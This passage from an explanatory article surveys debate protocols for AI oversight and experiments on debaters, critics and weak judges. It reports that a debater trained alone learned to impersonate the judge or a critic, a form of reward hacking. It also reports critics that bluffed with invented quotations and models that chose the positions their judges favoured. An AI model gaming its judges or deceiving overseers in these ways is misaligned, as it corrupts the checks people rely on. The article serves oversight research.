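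Instructions to the judge can also favor honesty. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule for a debater who exposes one false claim, even if that debater leaves the opponent's other claims unanswered. This protects an honest debater with few turns from an opponent who makes ten claims at once. But it would also defeat a sound case built from many pieces of weak evidence if one of them turned out to be wrong. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they overstated it.

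### Doubly-efficient debate

Some theorists have tried to design rules under which extra computing power doesn't help a liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start with a question that people could settle by following written instructions, if they had time for a huge number of small judgements. Their example is checking every passage of a long contract. The basic idea works as follows:

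1. Alice follows the instructions and writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob checks her work and names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it depends on.
4. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

If Alice is honest, Bob has no wrong step to name, however powerful he is. If she lies, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by redoing the steps. In an argument with 1,000 steps, Bob may have to check them all, but the judge checks only one. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less.

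The guarantee holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It also covers human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, but the honest side then wins with high probability rather than always.

In return, someone has to write down the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance. This gives up the main attraction of ordinary debate, that debaters can skip to the one point they disagree about. The honest debater must also correctly predict what a person would say about each step. A model that predicts this badly can lose even with the right answer, and the theorem doesn't protect it from this skill gap.

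### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets the debaters skip ahead. The difficulty is that an obfuscated argument has a flaw neither debater can find, so the protocol no longer requires Bob to find it.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
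3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A fixed rule works out what these imply for the claim above. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

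Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% probability, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 90%. If Alice said 60% was too low, she earns an average of 0.3 points times that round's weight. The weights grow each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early to a stubborn Bob can win back more than she lost by the time a person judges the last claim.

Now suppose Alice is lying and has split her claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice needs to pick one where he is badly wrong, but she can't find the false one either, so she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, whereas under the original rules Bob would have lost for failing to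 find it.

An honest Alice can win however powerful Bob is, if she can answer all the subclaims herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies. If each favorable study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. The multiplier, four in this case, is the argument's stability parameter, ρ. A conclusion that rests on 50 studies out of 99 has a ρ of 50, because a single error overturns it.

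If Alice's only argument is unstable, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one. After three researchers who later became co-authors found an error in an earlier version of the paper, the team corrected the definition of stability and, as a result, the main theorem.

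If Alice is dishonest, the guarantee is that some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her average score low. "Comparable" allows for a large factor here, since Bob's work contains the term 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so a developer has to train Bob well against the actual Alice. The developer can tell from Alice's average score whether training worked, and shouldn't trust her answers if that score falls below a known threshold.

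### Checking the structure instead of the claims

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) ask even less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates ρ from her statements and the rule for combining them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

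In the drug example, Bob picks at random one of the studies Alice counts as favorable. If her claim about the majority is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a quarter of these, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them. With three levels of subclaims, his chance of picking a wrong one every time is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch her 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims under each claim, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

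This Bob needs to know only how the argument fits together, not whether any subclaim is true. On every question, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. That is a better guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers a developer who has one very strong model and no equal to set against it. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers, the number of questions that Bob and the judge need between them still grows as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. With a ρ of 50 and three levels, that is about 125,000 questions.

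If Bob's only job is to sample, he may not be needed. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two debaters will have equal abilities, and they design proofs in which a checker verifies the work of a single AI system. One design works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If the result would survive errors in 1% of them, the checker needs on the order of a hundred judgements, however many the full computation used. Using one system removes the skill gap, but this design again can't handle delicate arguments, where a few wrong judgements could change the result.

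Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob could still lose the lorry debate because of his ignorance. Alice would offer two subclaims, that the sign gives 4.2 metres and that the papers give 4.0. Both are true, so sampling them would reveal no error. The theorem rules this out by assuming that correct subclaims always lead to the correct conclusion and that people can easily verify this before the debate continues. Here, people would have to notice that the figure in the papers excludes anything bolted to the roof.

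## Assigning sides at random

Handicaps and stricter rules change how well each debater can argue. Random side assignment leaves their strength alone and decides only who argues for which answer:

1. Write down two candidate answers, A and B.
2. Flip a coin to decide which debater argues for A. The other argues for B.
3. Flip again to decide who speaks first.
4. Give both debaters the same instructions, apart from the answer.

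The developer doesn't need to know which answer is true, because the coin flip determines only which debater argues for A and which for B. Random sides matter most in cross-play, because in self-play the same model argues for both answers however the coin lands.

### What the coin flip changes

Assigning sides by coin flip guarantees that the debaters disagree. Irving and colleagues suggest it for their game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, because two people might otherwise both choose to tell the truth. Two copies of a language model also tend to give the same answer to the same question. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest.

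The coin flip also makes each debater equally likely, before the debate, to have the true answer. Suppose instead that the stronger model always defends its own answer, which is right 84% of the time. A judge who recognised the model's writing style could ignore the arguments, pick its answer and be right just as often. But that judge would be trusting the model rather than checking it. An AI judge trained on such debates might well learn this shortcut. With random sides, picking the stronger model's answer is right only half the time.

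Assigning sides at random breaks any link between a debater's strength and whether its answer is correct. That link can help the judge, because a stronger model usually knows more. It can also do great harm if the stronger model picks false answers to deceive people on particular questions.

Assigning sides at random doesn't make the two answers equally plausible. A judge may have good reasons to favor one before the debate starts.

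### Mismatched debaters remain mismatched

Assigning sides at random doesn't narrow the skill gap. The table shows its effect in the simplified Elo model, assuming that both debaters have a truth advantage of 200 points. The figures are calculated from the model rather than measured in experiments.

| Stronger debater's lead | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy when the stronger debater wins | Accuracy when the weaker debater wins | Debates the weaker debater wins |
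|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 50% |
| 100 | 74% | 70% | 81% | 40% |
| 200 | 70% | 65% | 85% | 30% |
| 400 | 60% | 56% | 89% | 14% |
| 800 | 51% | 51% | 91% | 2% |

To see where the fourth row comes from, imagine 200 debates with a lead of 400 points. The stronger debater has the true answer in 100 of them and wins 97 of those. It has the false answer in the other 100 and wins 76 of those. Of its 173 wins, 97 are for the true answer, which is 56%. The weaker debater wins only 27 debates, but it has the true answer in 24 of them, which is 89%.

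If the stronger debater had the false answer every time, the judge would be right in only 24% of debates. With random sides, accuracy falls towards 50% as the gap in strength grows but never below it, so a badly mismatched debate becomes uninformative rather than systematically misleading.

A developer who knows the debaters' ratings can still learn from an upset. A win by the weaker debater is good evidence that its answer is correct, though upsets become rarer as the ratings gap grows. In this model, an upset can't raise the probability that the answer is correct above 91%, and it is weaker evidence if it came from a quirk of the judge, such as a preference for whichever answer appears first.

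Average accuracy is also of little use to someone with a single important question. When one debater leads by 400 points, the judge has a 97% chance of being right if the stronger debater is assigned the true answer and a 24% chance if the weaker one is, and nobody knows which of the two happened.

### One flip or two debates

A developer can assign sides by flipping a coin once per question, or run every question twice with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of debates. Single flips come out nearly even over thousands of questions, but luck can matter a lot in a small test. In about one in 20 tests of 100 single-flip debates, the stronger debater will have the true answer at least 60 times or at most 40 times. If that debater leads by 400 points, having the true answer 60 times would raise the judge's expected accuracy from 60% to 68%, and having it 40 times would lower it to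 53%. A developer with an answer key can avoid this imbalance without extra debates by shuffling a list in which each debater gets the true answer exactly half the time.

Khan and colleagues had this problem with their human judges. They assigned the adviser's answer at random in each consultancy, so some judges saw more false answers than others. To correct for that, they calculated each judge's accuracy separately for true and false answers and averaged the two. Repeating each question with the sides swapped would have been awkward, because people remember a question they have already judged. The repeat would need a different judge, whose ability might differ from the first judge's.

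Kenton and colleagues studied a related problem, the order in which the answers appear on the page. They compared putting the true answer first or second at random with generating a separate debate for each order. Average accuracy did not differ significantly, and using both orders reduced random variation only slightly, so they concluded that randomising the position is enough. However, both debaters were the same model, so the study did not test whether assigning sides at random once is enough when debaters differ in skill.

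Swapping has another use when the developer has to rely on an individual verdict. If the same answer wins both debates, the result can't be due to one debater simply being stronger. The Elo model makes this precise, if we treat the two debates as independent:

| Lead | Same answer wins both debates | Accuracy when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% of questions | 91% |
| 200 | 50% | 91% |
| 400 | 26% | 91% |

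The accuracy stays at 91% because the stronger debater's lead helps the true answer in one debate and hurts it by the same amount in the other. A larger gap only makes the two debates agree less often. On the remaining questions, the same debater wins with both answers, and the developer should treat these questions as undecided. Deciding them by coin flip would bring overall accuracy back to the figures in the first table, so the second debate helps by showing which verdicts to discard.

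Real debates are less independent than this, because a judge may favor one position no matter who defends it, as in the opinion tournament described in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Two verdicts may then agree because the judge already favored that position before the debates. Agreement is more convincing when it goes against the answer the judge gave before reading either debate.

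### A separate coin for speaking order

The second coin flip is necessary because speaking order can also give one side an advantage. Irving and colleagues explain that moving second in the hidden-digit game is at least as good as moving first, because the second player could copy any winning strategy the first player had by ignoring the opponent's latest move each time. The advantage was largest in the version that was hardest for the honest side, which used four pixels and didn't require the liar to name a digit. In that version, the honest side won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

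The argument doesn't carry over directly to prose, where the second speaker has a simpler advantage because their last statement can contain a claim that nobody gets to answer. Random order keeps this from always helping the same debater, but one side still has the advantage in each debate.

Irving and colleagues propose several remedies for the advantage of speaking last. If the debaters make their statements simultaneously, neither speaks last, but replies come a round late, and in a one-round debate neither can reply at all. Another remedy is to give the disadvantaged speaker extra points, called komi in Go. Unlike reversing the speaking order, this doesn't require a second debate, but the developer has to know how many points to give.

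Debates between copies are a good way to measure komi because no skill gap can explain the result. If the second speaker wins 60% of these debates after the developer has balanced the answers, then by the Elo formula, speaking second is worth about 70 points. The developer can correct for this the same way as for a skill gap, by raising the confidence that the second speaker needs to win. The right correction probably differs between judges and debate lengths, so the developer has to measure it again when either changes.

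Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If, by the end of the debate, the judge's opinion still shifts towards whoever spoke last, the debate hasn't settled the question. Komi would even out the wins in such debates but wouldn't make the verdicts more reliable.

The turn-taking debates in the opinion tournament show why speaking order and sides should be assigned at random separately. The second speaker had a strong advantage in most pairings, but the first speaker also chose its position. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model's own view, and models tended to pick the position this judge would like. The second speaker then had to take the other position, which was often the one the models favored.

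The actual judge was instructed to be objective rather than to play the described character. If it shared the debaters' usual views, the second speaker often had both the easier position and the last word. The researchers argue that assignment can't explain the imbalance, because each debater opened at least once and argued for both positions. That balances the debaters, but when both models choose the same position, it doesn't separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of defending the other position. Separate coin flips for order and position would have separated these effects.

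The debate format can change which debater looks stronger, so a skill gap measured in one format may not hold in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6 rating points ahead of GPT-4o in the turn-taking debates and 53 points behind it in the simultaneous ones.

### When the dishonest side won't argue

Assigning sides at random relies on a debater trying equally hard for either answer. A model trained to be honest may concede when assigned an answer it considers false. Khan and colleagues point out that if the model always conceded in such cases, the judge would be right 100% of the time on a test where the model knows every answer, but the method would be useless on questions where it doesn't. The debate would only reveal what the model already believes, which is easier to find out by asking. If the model were mistaken about a question, it would concede when assigned the true answer.

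If only one debater concedes, concessions can also hide a skill gap. Suppose the stronger debater leads by 400 points but concedes 30% of the debates in which it is assigned the false answer. The judge's accuracy with random sides rises from 60% to 72%, close to the 76% it would reach with equal debaters, but the judge is no better at recognizing the stronger debater's false arguments. If later training removes the concessions, accuracy falls back to 60%.

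Khan and colleagues found concessions harder to prevent on some kinds of question than on others. A long story usually contains quotations that the dishonest debater can use to make a wrong answer look plausible. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, debaters struggled to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. They often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own argument, and better prompts didn't solve the problem. Khan and colleagues expect models trained to be helpful, but not also trained to be honest, to argue better for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues also worry that honesty training may weaken the dishonest side, and they would like to repeat their experiments with models that haven't had it.

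Giving the liar special instructions isn't a good solution. It increases concessions, and it might make the two debaters' writing styles slightly different, which could let the judge spot the liar. It also requires the developer to know which answer is false.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater that doesn't concede may still argue less persuasively for a position it rejects. The opinion tournament, published in October 2025, tested this. The researchers collected 300 questions, such as whether a judge should accept a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. They put each question five times to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

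The simultaneous debates lasted three rounds, with about 200 words per statement, and the instructions forbade conceding. The strongest debater, o3, won 80% of its debates against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. In the turn-taking debates, o3 and Claude were almost equally persuasive when each argued for what it believed, and o3 came out ahead mainly because Claude lost more when it argued against its beliefs. The gap between two debaters can therefore depend on which of them believes its assigned answer, and assigning sides by coin flip doesn't take this into account.

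The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare the quality of paired arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's own view and one against it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as studies of people have found, but they don't know whether this applies to AI.

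A simpler explanation is that the judge had its own views. Few people or models would disagree about most of the researchers' example questions, such as whether to lie about one's qualifications. If the judge agreed with the debaters on such questions, their arguments for their own view would win more often even if those arguments were no better written. The researchers think the judge's beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions, though they didn't measure those beliefs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models argue badly for things they don't believe. It also can't show whether belief helps the true answer win, because the questions had no true answers.

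If belief does help, its effect on accuracy depends on what the debaters believe. Two copies of a model that believes the true answer will give the honest side an extra advantage. If both copies believe the wrong answer, the dishonest side will get that advantage instead, even when sides are assigned at random.

### Letting a debater choose its answer

Irving and colleagues force one side to lie in their experiments, but they would let both debaters choose freely when training AI systems. One reason is that nobody can define in advance what counts as fooling the judge, so they think it is better not to reward a debater for it. They also think developers shouldn't explicitly train AI systems to deceive people.

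Free choice has practical advantages as well. A model that only defends assigned answers doesn't learn to pick one, so the developer still has to run a debate for each question after training, or train another model to answer. When sides are assigned, someone also has to supply both answers, and if both are false, even a perfect judge will accept a false one. With free choice, a debater can propose a third answer or argue that the question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such admissions of ignorance when the debater can justify them.

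Kenton and colleagues examined a compromise that they call open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers, and its opponent has to take the other. They reused their existing debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each question, they asked the model directly, then labelled the copy that had argued for the answer it gave as the protagonist. Open consultancy works the same way with a single adviser, using only the consultancies in which the adviser happened to defend its preferred answer.

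The model preferred the true answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in open debate when the model was right, but much better in open debate when it was wrong, because the opponent then argued for the true answer. In open consultancy, the adviser was about as convincing when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so rewarding a model for convincing such a judge would reinforce its mistakes.

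Open debate did not improve accuracy overall. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy, because accepting the adviser's answer was usually right. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did worse in open debate. The case for open debate therefore depends on the questions that the model gets wrong, which are a small share of the test questions but matter most for supervision.

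These were ordinary debates with new labels, so the results don't show how debaters behave when they really have a choice. Kenton and colleagues propose testing a version in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer.

A later test suggests that models don't always choose to defend what they believe. In the opinion tournament, the researchers told a model that its goal was to convince the judge, described a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which position it wanted to defend. All four models nearly always chose their own view without the description of the judge, but switched away from it much more often with the description. Claude and Gemini switched more when they would face no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more when they would face one.

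Kenton and colleagues asked their model for its answer without telling it that it would have to convince a judge, so its choices probably reflected its beliefs. Debaters trained to win might instead learn to choose the answer the judge already prefers. If that answer were false, an equally strong opponent might expose it, but a weaker one might not.

How much this matters depends on the skill gap. In the Elo model, again with a truth advantage of 200 points, the choice of answer has no effect when the debaters are equal:

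| How often the chooser picks the true answer | Judge's accuracy, equal debaters | Judge's accuracy, chooser leads by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of the time | 76% | 85% |
| Half the time, like a coin flip | 76% | 60% |
| Never | 76% | 24% |

If one debater is much stronger and picks the true answer 84% of the time, letting it choose its side gives accuracy 25 percentage points higher than assigning sides at random. But that is only about 1 point better than accepting its answer without a debate, because the weaker opponent can rarely change the result. If the stronger debater picks false answers on purpose, free choice is 36 points worse than random sides. So free choice works well with an unequal pair mainly when the developer could have trusted the stronger model without a debate.

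Researchers who assign sides also have a response to the worry that this trains models to deceive. Khan and colleagues give both debaters identical instructions that don't mention lying, and recommend doing the same in training. Each copy learns to make the best case for whichever answer it is assigned. The model is still rewarded whenever it convinces the judge of a false answer, so the worry remains. But this can also happen when debaters choose their own sides, since a debater can pick a false answer that is likely to win.

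Irving and colleagues make a point about attempts to manipulate the judge that also supports assigning sides. Training is safer if debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a debater that suddenly stops being honest. A developer who relies only on debaters staying honest may never find out whether debate can correct a dishonest one. Assigning sides at random tests this in every debate, but it also gives the model practice in defending falsehoods.

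## When both debaters outclass the judge

When two debaters are equally strong, one of them will usually raise the right objection, no matter which of them has the true answer, but the judge still has to recognise it. In the lorry debate, Alice had no honest answer to Bob's point about the refrigeration unit, but she could bluff that such papers always give the full height. The judge would then have read one true statement and one false one, both of which sound informed. Swapping the sides wouldn't help a judge who knows nothing about vehicle papers, because Bob can bluff as well as Alice.

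A simple model shows what the judge has to contribute. Suppose that half of all answers are right and that a critic attacks every answer. The critic always finds the real flaw in a wrong answer and always invents one for a right answer. If the judge accepts a share g of the real flaws and a share b of the invented ones, then:

accuracy = 50% + (g − b) / 2

A judge who accepts 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the invented ones is right 80% of the time. A gullible judge who accepts 90% of both is right half the time, and so is a stubborn judge who accepts 10% of both. The critic in this model already finds every real flaw, so accuracy would rise only with a better judge or evidence that exposes invented flaws, not with a better critic.

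### Missing facts and weaker reasoning

A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it lacks facts or because it reasons badly. A developer can find out which by giving the judge everything the debaters know and seeing how well it does alone. A judge that only lacked facts can catch up by reading them, but one that reasons badly may still not see what follows from them.

In the reading test by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge was right 48% of the time without a debate, 76% with one, and 92.5% after reading the whole story. Nearly all of the judge's disadvantage therefore came from missing information, and debate closed about three fifths of that gap. If the judge had scored only 60% after reading the story, its disadvantage would have come mostly from weaker reasoning, and more quotations would have helped little.

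Kenton and colleagues found that on questions about a hidden text, every judge did best when it read the text directly. Debate is therefore a second choice for a judge who lacks only facts, useful when the source is too long to read or can't be shared.

People also miss arguments even when they have the facts to follow them. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of about two dozen wrong verdicts in debates between people. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. These shares overlap because a verdict could have several causes. Still, many of the errors would have remained even if the honest side had debated perfectly.

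### What the experiments up to 2024 found

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of them with experience of competitive debating. Judges were 6 percentage points more accurate in debates with human debaters than with GPT-4, but 6 points less accurate in consultancies with human advisers. Both differences could be due to chance, but they fit the deception rates. When arguing for false answers, human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

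Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they strengthened AI debaters and advisers. Their explanation is that models trained on human ratings already argue well for true answers, so extra drafts mostly improve their case for false ones. In a debate, the opponent improves too. With their strongest model as the adviser, the AI judge was right in only 54% of consultancies.

In both experiments, the judge couldn't see the story. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the facts but reasons less well than the debaters. They used nine sets of 128 questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, and compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

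| Judge | Questions about a hidden text | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better after a debate | Worse after a debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it when no information was hidden from it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative cases, and debate helped them a little or not at all.

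Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with four drafts. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on questions about a hidden text. On the other text questions, the debaters' ratings were close together and the judge's accuracy barely changed. On those questions, the judge could try to work out the answer itself, so it may have depended less on what the debaters wrote.

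Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges had too little practice at weighing two opposing cases, since developers train models mainly to answer questions directly. None of these experiments used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, so they couldn't show what debaters would learn to do when the judge is weak.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, published in May 2026, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and defended its solution. A critic running on the same model then said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the proposer.

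Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The measure penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, that judge has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%.

The table shows how much the critic changed this score, in percentage points. It also shows how often the judge worked through the claims itself before reaching a correct verdict. The researchers determined this by reviewing transcripts.

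| Debater model and judge | Task | Change with critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

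The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two changes could be due to chance.

A debater's lead over the judge in solving problems was a poor guide to whether its criticism would help. Both Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B solved about 9 percentage points more programming problems than their judges, yet only the Qwen critic helped. Whether criticism helped depended on the critic's lead over the judge in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. That lead was less than a point in one of the two pairings where criticism didn't help, and in the other the judge was slightly better.

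Those two judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, summarising the disagreement instead of testing it. In the other three pairings, the critic pointed to something the judge could check, such as an input that would make the program fail. With a critic, these judges approved incorrect solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

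Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic has an advantage and the judge checks its claims. In their data, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

The experiment also leaves out the hardest case, where the critic might be lying and a judge is most valuable. These critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody trained them to win. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have accepted the critic's opinion and done about as well without a judge.

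### Training debaters against a weak judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, shows what critics learn when they are rewarded only for winning. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles, solving competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and attacking the solutions as Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

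When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob as an opponent, Alice didn't develop these tricks. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, while accuracy without Bob declined.

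This success depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his criticism grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. In a similar experiment that the paper discusses, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffs. He invented quotations, claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and added bold type and capital letters. His valid points were nearly always about copying mistakes rather than mathematical errors. The judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

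In another test, the researchers used the answer key to train one version of Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were correct, and it learned to do this accurately. They rewarded a second version for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Making the debaters equally strong would not have fixed either problem.

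When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. Training averages over many verdicts, so a model can still improve with a poor judge, but someone who has to act on a single verdict doesn't benefit from that averaging.

### The same debaters before different judges

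In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment that varied the judges but kept the same debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One statement in each pair was true. The judges chose a statement before and after each debate.

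The researchers divided the people so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. The AI results below are for judges whose instructions included no such belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
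| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people at all (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The results are encouraging about people's ability to change their minds, but their verdicts were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma did much better. The AI models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate could add little. The people had more to learn, like judges who can't see the story.

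Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. The human judges don't fit this pattern easily, since their gap was presumably the largest and they still improved. The researchers call the interpretation tentative, because people differ from AI models in more than ability. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

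They then told AI judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but was still wrong about 80% of the time. These figures may reflect how the models followed instructions more than how well they judged, because the prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

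### Wider gaps and more persuasive debaters

Engels and colleagues also used their Elo ratings to measure how often oversight succeeds as the gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens. Besides debate, they tested Mafia (a game in which some players hide their roles), finding backdoors in code, and a war game. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given Elo gap, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

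Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages. If each stage succeeds 85% of the time and all of them must succeed, a chain of four succeeds 52% of the time. The Elo gap here is between the overseer and the debaters, so making the debaters equally strong doesn't reduce it.

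AI systems have also become more persuasive since the first experiments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the strongest debaters available. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Getting someone to donate is different from getting them to accept a false answer, but a developer can no longer assume, as one could with GPT-4, that poor arguments will expose a dishonest AI debater.

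### Checks to run before trusting a verdict

A developer can test the judge before relying on it. The first, second and fourth checks below need questions with known answers, ideally ones that take experts a long time to settle.

| Check | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge alone | Accuracy with the question only, after a debate, and with all the evidence | Accuracy after a debate is no higher than with the question only |
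| 2. The critic against the judge | How well each sorts right answers from wrong ones when working alone | The critic is no better than the judge |
| 3. The judge's checking | How often it tests a claim, and how many planted false claims it accepts | It repeats claims without testing them, or checks less after hearing a critic |
| 4. Stronger debaters | Accuracy in self-play as both copies improve | Accuracy stays flat or falls while the judge grows more confident |

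The first check shows whether debate adds anything and what kind of gap the judge has. With 500 questions in each condition, a difference of less than about 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise. A developer should also look separately at the wrong answers the judge approves and the right answers it rejects. Approving wrong answers does more harm in training because it teaches the model to produce more of them.

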